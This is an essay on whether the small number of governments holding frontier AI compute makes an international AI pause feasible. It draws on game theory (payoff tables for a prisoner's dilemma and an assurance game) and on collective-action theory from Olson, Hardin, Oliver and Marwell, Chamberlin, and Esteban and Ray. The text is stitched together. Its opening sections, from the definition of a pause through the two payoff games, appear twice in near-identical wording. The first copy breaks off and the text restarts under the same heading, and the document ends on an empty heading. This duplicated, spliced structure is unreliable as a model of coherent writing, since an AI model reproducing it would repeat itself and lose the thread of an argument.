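# Group size and collective action among the governments that could agree to an AI pause

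## Why the number of states might matter for an AI pause

An AI pause is an agreed halt to the development of AI models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Later proposals rely on governments, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and a country that stops alone may lose ground to other countries. Only a few governments have authority over the companies and chips needed to develop such models. Since the 1960s, many economists and political scientists have held that small groups secure shared benefits more easily than large ones. If that is true of governments, the small number with this authority is a reason to think a pause is feasible.

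### Pausing, pacing and compute

How much AI development a pause would stop depends on the limits it sets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that limits training runs by the amount of computation they use, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, roughly a single sum done by a chip. The draft treaty bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover runs of a size companies had already completed by 2025. People could keep using existing models.

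Pacing means slowing AI development without halting it, though Lifland, Halstead and colleagues count a pause as its simplest form in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). They suggest that the US government could impose a temporary pause by requiring AI companies to spend all their compute on running models for outside customers. For a slower pace, it could require perhaps at least 70% of compute for that purpose and at least 25% for safety research carried out in the open, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable. Support for pacing is therefore weak evidence of support for a pause. The two also differ in how hard they are to police, since a single large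 training run breaks a pause, while detecting a breach of an agreed pace requires measurement.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, report that the compute used to train top models grew about 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. They want limits on compute because officials can count it, whereas they cannot count danger. Frontier AI compute is the stock of advanced AI chips large enough to train or run the most capable models, and such a stock is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues point out that the chips are expensive and specialised and that frontier development takes thousands of them. Their draft would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

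For the purposes of a pause, a government holds compute when the chips are on its territory or belong to companies that must obey its laws. The number of governments that could break a pause may grow even if none of them acquires more chips. As Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge, better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Any fixed compute threshold therefore goes out of date.

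### A safer world as a collective good

A pause offers a lower chance of catastrophe, above all of a developer losing control of a system more capable than its makers. This lower risk is a collective good, meaning that once someone has provided it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from any member of the group. National defence and clean air are standard examples. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call loss of control a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival. If the United States and China held back and the danger fell, it would also fall for Brazil and Nigeria, though those two countries would have given nothing up.

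The gains from advancing AI go mainly to whoever advances it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists these gains as influence over technical standards, access to new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage. Each government therefore weighs its own gain against its share of a common danger.

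States do not share all the dangers of AI. When one state falls behind militarily, its rival gains, and a pause helps the first state only by holding the rival back. The argument that a pause is a collective good best fits the danger of losing control of AI, and it is weaker for a government that thinks loss of control is unlikely.

### Two governments, two games

Suppose there are two governments, A and B. Each one that stops makes the world safer by an amount worth 4 to A and 4 to B. A government that stops loses 6 in trade, military advantage and so on. (The numbers are invented.) If both stop, each gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. If only A stops, A gets 4 − 6 = −2, while B gets 4 and loses nothing. If neither stops, both get 0. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

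| | B stops | B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stops** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A advances** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by advancing and 2 by stopping. If B advances, A gets 0 by advancing and −2 by stopping. A does better by advancing either way, and so does B, so both advance and get 0 when they could each have had 2 by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint refusal.

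The 4 in the corner is the reward for free riding, which means enjoying a collective good while leaving others to provide it. B benefits from the safety that A's pause provides while continuing its own programme. Fear matters as well as greed, because a government with no wish to exploit the other would still avoid the −2 from pausing alone.

Many people in the industry describe the AI race in these terms. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, refers to intense pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In a formal model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries can similarly get stuck in a position where neither gains by changing course alone, though both would gain by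 changing together. However, the countries in the model choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme, and one of them is certain to build the technology eventually, so the model is a better guide to pacing than to a pause.

In another version of the game, a government that advances alone runs so much risk of losing control of its own system that this outcome is worth 1 to it instead of 4. The other payoffs stay the same.

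| | B stops | B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stops** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **A advances** | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers to stop if B stops, because 2 is better than 1, but still prefers to advance if B advances. The game has two stable outcomes, both players stopping and both advancing, and each player prefers the first. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Neither player is tempted to cheat a partner who is sure to comply, but each lacks confidence that the other will comply.

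Which table is more accurate depends on how governments rate the danger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when advancing alone becomes worse than joint restraint. Suppose winning is worth W, catastrophe is worth −D, joint restraint is worth 0, and a project has probability p of ending in catastrophe. The expected value of advancing alone is then (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad.

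Roussel and colleagues use a richer model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and find a wide middle zone where each state would pause if the other paused but race if the other raced. They assume here that two states are equally matched, the winner gets everything, and there is little uncertainty about whether the technology can work. Their formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but that each state would still race if the other did until catastrophe is nearly nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

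Even in an assurance game, a government may need high confidence that its rival will stop before it should stop too. In the second table, A should stop only if it puts the chance that B will stop above two in three. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that imperfect verification could suffice because a race between the United States and China would be so much worse than mutual restraint. They assign payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for being left behind, so a government needs only a one-in-nine chance that its rival will comply. But those payoffs make being left behind only slightly worse than racing together. If the −2 in the second table were −20, as it might be for a government that expected to end up at its rival's mercy, the confidence required would rise to 95%. The fear of losing can therefore prevent an agreement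 even though the game is still an assurance game. I suspect that people who think a pause feasible and people who don't disagree more about how bad losing would be than about which game the governments are playing.

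## Why the number of states might matter for an AI pause

An AI pause is an agreed halt to the development of more capable frontier models, the most advanced AI systems of their day. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Later proposals rely on governments, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and a country that stops alone may lose ground to other countries. Only a few governments have authority over the companies and chips that frontier development depends on. Since the 1960s, many economists and political scientists have held that small groups secure shared benefits more easily than large ones. If this is true of governments, the small number of AI powers is a reason to think a pause is feasible.

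### Pausing, pacing and compute

How much a pause would stop depends on where it sets the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets limits in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single calculation done by a chip. Its draft treaty bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies had already completed by 2025. People could keep using existing models.

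Pacing means slowing AI development without halting it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could impose a temporary pause by requiring AI companies to spend all their compute on running models for outside customers. For a slower pace, the government could set minimum shares of perhaps 70% for that purpose and 25% for safety research carried out in the open, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They count a pause as the simplest form of pacing. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the two. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a pause would be both infeasible and undesirable. Support for pacing is therefore weak evidence of support for a pause. The two also differ in how hard they are to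 police, since a single large training run breaks a pause, while detecting a breach of an agreed pace requires measurement.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) report that the compute behind top models grew about 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. They want limits on compute because officials can count it, unlike danger. Frontier AI compute, the stock of advanced AI chips large enough to train or run the most capable models, is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues point out that the chips are expensive and specialised and that frontier development takes thousands of them. Their draft would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

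For the purposes of a pause, a government holds compute when the chips are on its territory or belong to companies that must obey its laws. The number of governments that could break a pause may grow even if no chips change hands because, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge, better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Any fixed threshold goes out of date for the same reason.

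### A safer world as a collective good

A pause offers a lower chance of catastrophe, above all of a developer losing control of a system more capable than its makers. That lower risk is a collective good, meaning a benefit that, once provided, cannot feasibly be withheld from any member of the group, such as national defence or clean air. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call the harm from loss of control a "public cost" because it threatens the developer and its rival alike. If the United States and China paused and the danger fell, it would also fall for Brazil and Nigeria, though those two countries would have given nothing up.

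The gains from advancing AI go mainly to whoever advances it. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) list these gains as influence over standards, access to new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage. Each government therefore weighs its own gain against its share of a common danger.

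States do not share all the dangers of AI. When a state falls behind militarily, its loss is its rival's gain, and a pause helps it only by holding the rival back. The argument that a pause is a collective good best fits the danger of losing control of AI, and it is less persuasive to a government that thinks loss of control unlikely.

### Two governments, two games

Suppose there are two governments, A and B. Each one that stops makes the world safer, which is worth 4 to A and 4 to B. A government that stops also loses 6 in trade, military advantage and so on. (The numbers are invented.) If both stop, each gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. If only A stops, A gets 4 − 6 = −2, and B gets 4 without stopping. If neither stops, both get 0.

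| | B stops | B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stops | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A advances | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by advancing and 2 by stopping. If B advances, A gets 0 by advancing and −2 by stopping. A does better by advancing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both advance and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint refusal.

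The 4 is the reward for free riding, which means enjoying a collective good while leaving others to provide it. When A stops alone, B enjoys the safety that A's pause provides and keeps its own programme running. Fear matters as well as greed, because even a government with no wish to exploit the other would want to avoid the −2 from stopping alone.

People in the industry often describe the AI race as a collective action problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, refers to intense pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem a prisoner's dilemma. In a formal model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries can likewise get stuck where neither gains by changing course alone, though both would gain by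 changing together. However, the countries in the model choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme, and one of them is certain to build the technology eventually, so the model is a better guide to pacing AI development than to pausing it.

Suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but a government that advances alone runs such a high risk of losing control of its own system that the outcome is worth 1 to it instead of 4.

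| | B stops | B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stops | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| A advances | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B stops, A now prefers to stop as well, because stopping gives A 2 and advancing gives it 1. If B advances, A still prefers to advance. The game has two stable outcomes, both stopping and both advancing, and both players prefer the first. Game theorists call it an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Neither player gains by cheating a partner who is sure to comply, so each needs confidence that the other will.

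Which table is more accurate depends on how governments rate the danger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for joint restraint to be better than advancing alone. Let W be the value of winning, −D the value of catastrophe, and p the chance that a project ends in catastrophe, with joint restraint valued at 0. Advancing alone is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, which drops below 0 once p exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

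Roussel and colleagues use a richer model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and find a wide middle zone where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. If two states are equally matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. But each state would still race if the other did, until catastrophe is nearly nine times as bad.

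An assurance game can still end in a race, because each government may need high confidence that the other will stop. In the second table, A should stop only if it thinks the chance that B will stop is above two in three. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, because a race between the United States and China would be so much worse than mutual restraint. They choose payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for being left behind. With these payoffs, a government needs only a one-in-nine chance that its rival will comply. But they make being left behind only slightly worse than racing together. If the payoff for being left behind in the second table fell from −2 to −20, as it might for a government that expected to end up at its rival's mercy, the confidence needed would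 rise to 95%.

### The argument from small numbers

David Hume explained in 1739–40 why the number of people in an agreement might matter (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* reprints the passage). Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson generalised the claim in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

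The first table, the prisoner's dilemma, supports Hume if the governments face the same choice every year. If A breaks the agreement, B gets −2 by pausing alone and 0 by resuming development, so B will resume, and A knows it. Breaking the agreement earns A 4 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while keeping it earns 2 every year, which adds up to more by the third. Now suppose there are five governments with the same costs and benefits. If A breaks the agreement, each of the other four still gets 4 × 4 − 6 = 10 from continuing to pause, against 0 if they all give up. Their threat to abandon the pause is therefore hard to believe, and A can free-ride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that the victim of a cheat in a two-party exchange can refuse to go along, but the contributors in a large group cannot refuse without harming themselves.

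That sum is right only if each government's restraint adds the same amount of safety. This may not be true for AI, since a single reckless project could be enough for disaster. A pause would then be closer to a weakest-link good, whose level is set by the member who does least. The four who held back would get little from their restraint, and their threat to resume would be believable again. Small numbers would still help, because each added government is another that might break its word. If each has a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, a pause between two governments has an 81% chance of holding, a pause among five has a 59% chance, and a pause among ten has a 35% chance.

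The strongest case for a pause among a few governments rests on the chips needed to train a frontier model. Few governments hold enough of them, and outsiders can see and count much of the stock. Each of these governments matters enough that the others would notice and respond if it defected, and there are few enough of them to negotiate together. They don't need a world government or friendly relations to reach an agreement. On this argument, a pause is feasible while few governments hold enough chips, and becomes less feasible as chips spread and algorithms improve.

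Roussel and colleagues justify a two-player model by the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent, and add that more players would probably leave less room for a moratorium. They take that expectation from an earlier model of AI races and do not derive it in their own. Scher and colleagues treat the United States and China as the essential parties and limit the number of governments whose consent an amendment would need. They estimate that a pact between those two, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years.

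### Three doubts

The number of governments may not determine whether they pause. Both tables above have two players, but one ends in a race and the other can end in a pause because a payoff changed. Small groups also tend to differ from large ones in ways that have little to do with size. Their members often know each other, want similar things and can watch what the others do. Critics of Olson, among them Russell Hardin and Elinor Ostrom, argued that costs, differences among members and rules matter more than the number of members. If they are right, a large group of governments with good rules could achieve a pause even if two hostile governments could not.

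Another doubt concerns the role of a dominant member, one much larger than the rest. Olson thought a group was most likely to succeed when one member gained enough from the collective good to provide it alone. The United States is the obvious candidate in AI, but having a large stock of chips doesn't mean it would gain the most from a pause, and it may have the most to lose. It also can't make itself much safer by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, for some parameter values, the front-runner pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard races to overtake it.

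Findings about people and firms may not hold for rival states. Much of the evidence on group size comes from laboratory volunteers, villagers and companies, most of whom live under a government that can punish theft and enforce contracts. Even in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a two-person exchange, cheating would commonly be illegal. No court can enforce an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The gains from cheating may also be much larger for states. A villager who breaks a forest rule gains some firewood, but a government that manages a breakout (a secret or open return to development during a pause) might gain a lead that its rival can never reverse. In that case, the benefits of continued cooperation would never overtake the gains from cheating. A state is also made up of many people and its leaders change, so the government that signs a pause may not be the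 one that has to keep it.

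## Olson's argument for small groups and Hardin's correction

Before the 1960s, most social scientists assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. They expected farmers, for example, to organise and lobby for a law that would benefit them all. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that a common interest is not enough. Each farmer benefits from the law whether or not he helped to pass it, so a rational farmer may leave the lobbying to others even if he fully agrees with the goal. Olson used a short piece of algebra to make a partial exception for small groups, which is the part of his theory that bears on a pause among a few governments.

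### How much of the good one member will buy

Let V be what a collective good is worth to the whole group, C the cost of providing it, and F the fraction of V that goes to one particular member. That member gains F × V. If it acts on its own, it keeps buying the good for as long as one more unit adds more to its own benefit than to its costs. It stops where

F × (marginal benefit to the group) = marginal cost,

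Marginal benefit and marginal cost are the benefit and cost of one more unit of the good. The group as a whole would do best to continue until the full marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. Because F, the member's share of the group's benefit, is less than 1, the member stops too early.

Suppose a group has three members, each unit of the good is worth 12 to the group, and the first unit costs 1, the second 2, and so on. (The numbers are invented.) The group does best with 12 units. The largest member gets half the benefit, or 6 per unit, so on its own it would buy 6 units. The other two get a quarter each, or 3 per unit, so on its own each would buy 3. Olson warned against adding these amounts to reach 12, because the units the largest member buys also go to the other two. They already have 6 units for nothing, twice what each would have bought, so they buy none, and the group ends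 up with 6.

The largest member pays 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 for a benefit of 36, which leaves it with 15. The small members get 18 each and pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of bodies like the United Nations and NATO. Inequality still helps the group here, because if the three members had equal shares, each would gain 4 from a unit, and buying would stop at four units instead of six.

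The largest member can threaten to buy less unless the others help, but Olson pointed out that it would lose more from carrying out the threat than they would, so they have little reason to believe it. The threat works only if the member can bind itself in advance. In the example, a largest member that could commit itself to buying nothing would get three units from the others, worth 18 to it, which is more than the 15 it nets by buying six itself. Without that commitment, it would want to raise the total to six once the others had bought three, and the others know this.

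Olson found that voluntary action brings a group to the right amount only if each member pays the same fraction of the cost of each additional unit as it receives of the benefit. The largest member then pays 6 towards the twelfth unit and gains 6 from it, the small members pay 3 and gain 3, and all of them want twelve. Under any other division, some member's share of the cost exceeds its share of the benefit, and that member stops contributing early. Olson gives the example of a tenant farmer who supplies all the labour and fertiliser but keeps only part of the crop, and so uses too little of both. Governments could in principle write the right shares into a treaty, but they would first have to agree on how much each of them gains, and each would have a reason to understate its own gain.

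### When one member pays for everything

A group may get too little of a collective good, or none. Collective goods often have a high starting cost, because half a bridge is useless and because somebody may have to set up an organisation first. So Olson asked separately whether any member would pay for the good at all. A member will pay the whole cost (C) alone if its share (F) of the group's total gain (V) is worth more than that cost, so that F × V > C, or equivalently F > C/V.

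If a good costs 15 and is worth 100 in total to a group of four members with equal shares, each member gains 25 and would pay the 15 alone rather than go without. In a group of ten with equal shares, each gains 10, so none would pay the 15 alone. The largest group with equal shares in which a member would pay alone is six, where each gains about 16.7; with seven members, each gains about 14.3. But if one of the ten members gets half of the benefit, it gains 50 and will pay, and the other nine free-ride.

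Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for some of it alone. The group of four and the unequal group of ten are privileged, but the group of ten equal members is not. The member that makes a group privileged must benefit a lot from the good, and being able to pay a lot is not enough. A member with nine-tenths of the group's money but only a tenth of the benefit would gain 10, so it would not pay 15.

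Groups that are not privileged come in two kinds. In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to provide the good alone, but the group is small enough that each member's contribution noticeably affects how much of the good is provided. In a latent group, no single contribution has a noticeable effect. Olson thought latent groups would provide none of the good without coercion or a separate reward for contributors.

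The sociologists Oliver and Marwell point out in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that if a large group is defined as one in which no contribution makes a difference, then "large groups fail" is true by definition. Olson saw this problem and instead made the empirical claim that the goods large groups want generally cost more than any one member's small share of the benefit. That claim could be false, and most of the later argument has been about when it is false.

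### Small shares, unnoticed contributions and the cost of organising

Olson had three separate reasons for expecting large groups to do worse than small ones. People often treat the reasons as a single argument, although one may apply to a group when another doesn't.

The algebra above covers only the size of each member's share. Olson's market example shows how quickly the incentive to help disappears as that share shrinks. Firms in an industry all want a higher price, and they can get one by producing less. Suppose a 1% cut in the industry's output raises the price by 4%, and ignore production costs. A firm with a quarter of the market that cuts its own output by 4% reduces the industry's output by 1%, so it sells 4% less at a price 4% higher and roughly breaks even. Restraint begins to pay at this share. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, a firm that cuts its output by 10% raises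 the price by only 0.04% and loses almost a tenth of its income. Restraint would pay for a firm that small only if a 1% cut in the industry's output raised the price by 1,000%.

Olson argued that when one member of a large organisation stops paying dues, the loss adds nothing noticeable to anyone else's burden, so nobody else stops paying because of it. A rational member therefore has no reason to keep paying for fear that the organisation will collapse if he stops. Olson also thought loyalty was too weak to make members pay, and he gave the state as evidence. Governments can draw on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and they provide law and order that everyone needs, yet every major state in modern history has had to levy taxes because it could not support itself on voluntary contributions.

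The group also has organising costs, because somebody has to find the members, get them to agree and keep track of who has paid. The group bears these costs before it has any of the good, which makes the first unit especially expensive.

Coercion can solve all three problems. So can what Olson called selective incentives, which are private rewards that go only to contributors, such as the cheap insurance that early trade unions offered their members. The political scientist Russell Hardin objected that selective incentives better explain how an organisation survives than how it began, since a union has to exist before it can offer insurance.

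A handful of governments can negotiate together and watch each other, but that doesn't give any of them a large F. Each may still lose more from a pause than it gains from its share of the added safety.

### Hardin's k

Hardin argued in 1971 that collective action has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players, so whatever helps two players cooperate, such as playing repeatedly, might also help a group. In his book *Collective Action* (1982), he wrote that he thought Olson had confused sorting groups by whether any member would provide the collective good alone with sorting them by size. The two often go together, but they don't logically have to.

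Hardin replaced group size with a number he called k, the size of a subgroup that "just barely stands to benefit from providing the good" when nobody outside the subgroup helps (quoted from his book in Wikisum's *Hardin*, an archived set of student notes). Hardin called such a subgroup efficacious. A privileged group has a k of 1. If k is 2, no member would provide the good alone, but two members could provide it together and both benefit. An intermediate group, on this view, has a k a little above 1. The total number of members, n, has no effect of its own.

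How k changes as a group grows depends on the good. Suppose again that the good is worth 100 and costs 15, and that members divide the 100 equally. In a group of ten, each member gains 10, so one member would not pay for the good alone, but two would pay for it together because they gain 20. So k is 2. In a group of a hundred, each member gains 1, so k is 16. In a group of any size, the subgroup must contain more than 15% of the members, because it must receive more than 15% of the benefit. This is the case Olson described, in which larger groups need larger coalitions.

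A good is in joint supply if its cost does not rise with the number of members who enjoy it and one member's enjoyment takes nothing from another's. A lighthouse, for example, costs the same whether ten ships use it or a thousand. If such a good costs 15 and each member gains 10 from it, the combined gain of any two members covers the cost, however large the group is.

| Members | Gain each, if they divide 100 | k | Gain each, in joint supply | k |
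| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 151 | 10 | 2 |

k is lower when some members gain more than others. Suppose a hundred members divide a total gain of 100. If three of them gain 6 each, their combined gain of 18 is enough for them to provide the good for the other 97, so k falls from 16 to 3.

A low k makes provision possible but doesn't guarantee it. Hardin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the k members face a collective action problem of their own, which may get worse if they feel it is unfair that everyone else is free-riding. How hard that problem is depends on whether the good is divisible. Suppose k is 2 and each of the two is to pay 7.5. If 7.5 buys half of the good, the payer gets a benefit of only 5 from it, so each does better by not paying, and the two are in a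 prisoner's dilemma. If the good can only be provided whole, both must pay to get it, so neither can free-ride on the other. But in a group of ten, each can still hold out in the hope that one of the other eight will pay instead.

For an AI pause, Hardin's question is how many governments would have to stop for those governments to be better off even if all the others carried on. If two would be enough, the number of other states hardly matters. If a third government could undo the benefit by racing ahead alone, at least three would have to stop, and that number rises with every further government that becomes able to do the same.

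### Why a larger group may need fewer contributors

Olson used joint supply to explain why a lobby welcomes new members and a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high, wishes it had fewer. Firms gain no less from an industry tax break when another firm also benefits, whereas each sale that a newcomer makes at the cartel's high price is a sale that the others lose. The cartel also needs every firm that stays in the market to join, because one firm outside it can expand and take the whole gain, so any holdout has great bargaining power. (A pause resembles a cartel to the extent that a government outside it can win the markets and the military lead that the members give up.) But Olson did not consider how joint supply affects his claim about group size.

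Oliver and Marwell agree with Olson about goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of users. They give the example of a university department that asks its staff to buy shared computer terminals out of their research grants. A $500 terminal improves each person's chance of finding one free by a tenth in a department of ten and by a hundredth in a department of a hundred. Buying one is therefore worthwhile only for someone who values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department, or more than $50,000 in the large one. They had to invent a rule against private terminals to make the example work, because a buyer can usually keep goods of this sort to himself.

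When supply is joint, a larger group is more likely to include someone who will pay. Suppose one computer user in a hundred has the money and the desire to connect the whole site to an outside network. The chance that a site includes such a person is about 10% with 10 users and 63% with 100, and a site with 1,000 users is almost certain to include one.

Oliver and Marwell then show that the number of people needed can fall as the group grows. In their example, users of a computer system want a software package that costs $125, and the average user would give $5. If all users would give the same amount, it takes 25 of them, whether there are a hundred users or ten thousand. If they would give different amounts, a larger group has more very generous users, so fewer people can cover the cost. The table below gives the smallest number who could pay for the package. In the symmetric case, the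 amounts users would give are spread evenly on both sides of the average. In the skewed case, a few users would give several times as much as the rest.

| Users | All alike | Symmetric differences | Skewed differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

In the last row of the skewed column, seven people provide the package for ten thousand, and six of them give between $18 and $22. This also weakens Olson's point about the cost of organising. Organising is expensive when many people have to contribute, and a large group may need fewer contributors than a small one. Those contributors have to find each other, but Oliver and Marwell expect that they often will, since very rich people tend to know other very rich people, and the residents who would suffer most from a new expressway live next to one another along its route.

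They also cite evidence that large groups are more active. In a study of the 1960s riots in American cities, the size of a city's Black population predicted disorder better than anything else, and a study of campus protests found the same for the size of the student body. These results show that a large population is more likely to produce some collective action, but not that it gets closer to what its members want. A protest by 200 people out of 40,000 is consistent with almost everyone free riding.

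The result about contributors also depends on how the group grows. In the software example, new members come from the same population as existing ones, so a larger group has more large contributors as well as more small ones. A group of states would grow differently, because the few with large AI industries are already known. Extending a pause from ten governments to a hundred would add ninety with little to contribute.

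### Smaller contributions, larger totals

The software example treats each person's gift as fixed, but in practice people may give less when they see others giving. The political scientist John Chamberlin examined this response in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (1974). He found that for a good in joint supply, each member contributes less as the group grows but the total rises, which supports only part of Olson's claim.

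Imagine identical people who each have 60 to spend. Each person's well-being is the money he keeps multiplied by the total that the group spends on a collective good. (The example is a simple special case.) A person on his own does best by spending 30 and keeping 30. In a group, each person goes on contributing until the money he has left equals the group's total spending, which gives these figures:

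| Members | Each spends | Group's total | Best total for the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 270 |
| 59 | 1 | 59 | 1,770 |

Olson wrote that larger groups fall further short of the best amount, and also that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". The table supports the first claim but contradicts the second. A group of 59 gets a thirtieth of the best amount for its size, but this is still more than a group of nine gets.

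Chamberlin's result requires a normal good, meaning that when others provide one more unit, a member cuts its own contribution by less than one unit, so the total rises. It also requires joint supply, meaning that adding members doesn't reduce what each gets from a given amount of the good. Suppose instead that crowding cuts each member's benefit to a half when there are 16 members and to a tenth when there are 10,000. In the example, total spending stays below 60 for any group size, so each member of the group of 10,000 gets about 6, compared with 30 for a person alone. Any crowding that keeps growing with group size, even slowly, eventually outweighs a total that has stopped growing.

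Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), go further and show that larger groups can do better even when members have to divide the prize. In their model, several groups compete for a prize, such as a share of a government budget, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Whether larger groups do better depends on how quickly additional effort becomes harder for a member to supply as that member contributes more.

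In the simplest case, the winners split the prize equally. Each member of a group four times as large then stands to win a quarter as much, and so tries less hard. How much less depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises. If it rises with the square of effort, the cost of a little more effort is proportional to the effort already made, so members cut their effort to a quarter and the group's total stays the same. If it rises with the cube, they cut their effort only by half, and the total doubles. If it rises with the power of 1.5, they cut their effort to a sixteenth, and the total falls to a quarter. These figures leave out the effect of the group's own size on the odds, which is small when it has many rivals. If part of the prize is in joint supply, meaning that one member's benefit doesn't reduce another's, larger groups can have the advantage at lower powers too.

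Esteban and Ray think it is common for contributing to get steeply harder the more a person gives. People who give time have only 24 hours in a day, and people who give money find each further sum harder to spare unless they can borrow freely. They also find that when the prize is purely private, each member of a larger group receives less, even where the group is more likely to win.

Large groups gain in this model because many people share the burden and each does a little. A government can contribute a little to a fund for AI safety research or slow its companies slightly, but it has less room to contribute just a little to a pause, because a single large training run can break it.

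### Sums, best shots and weakest links

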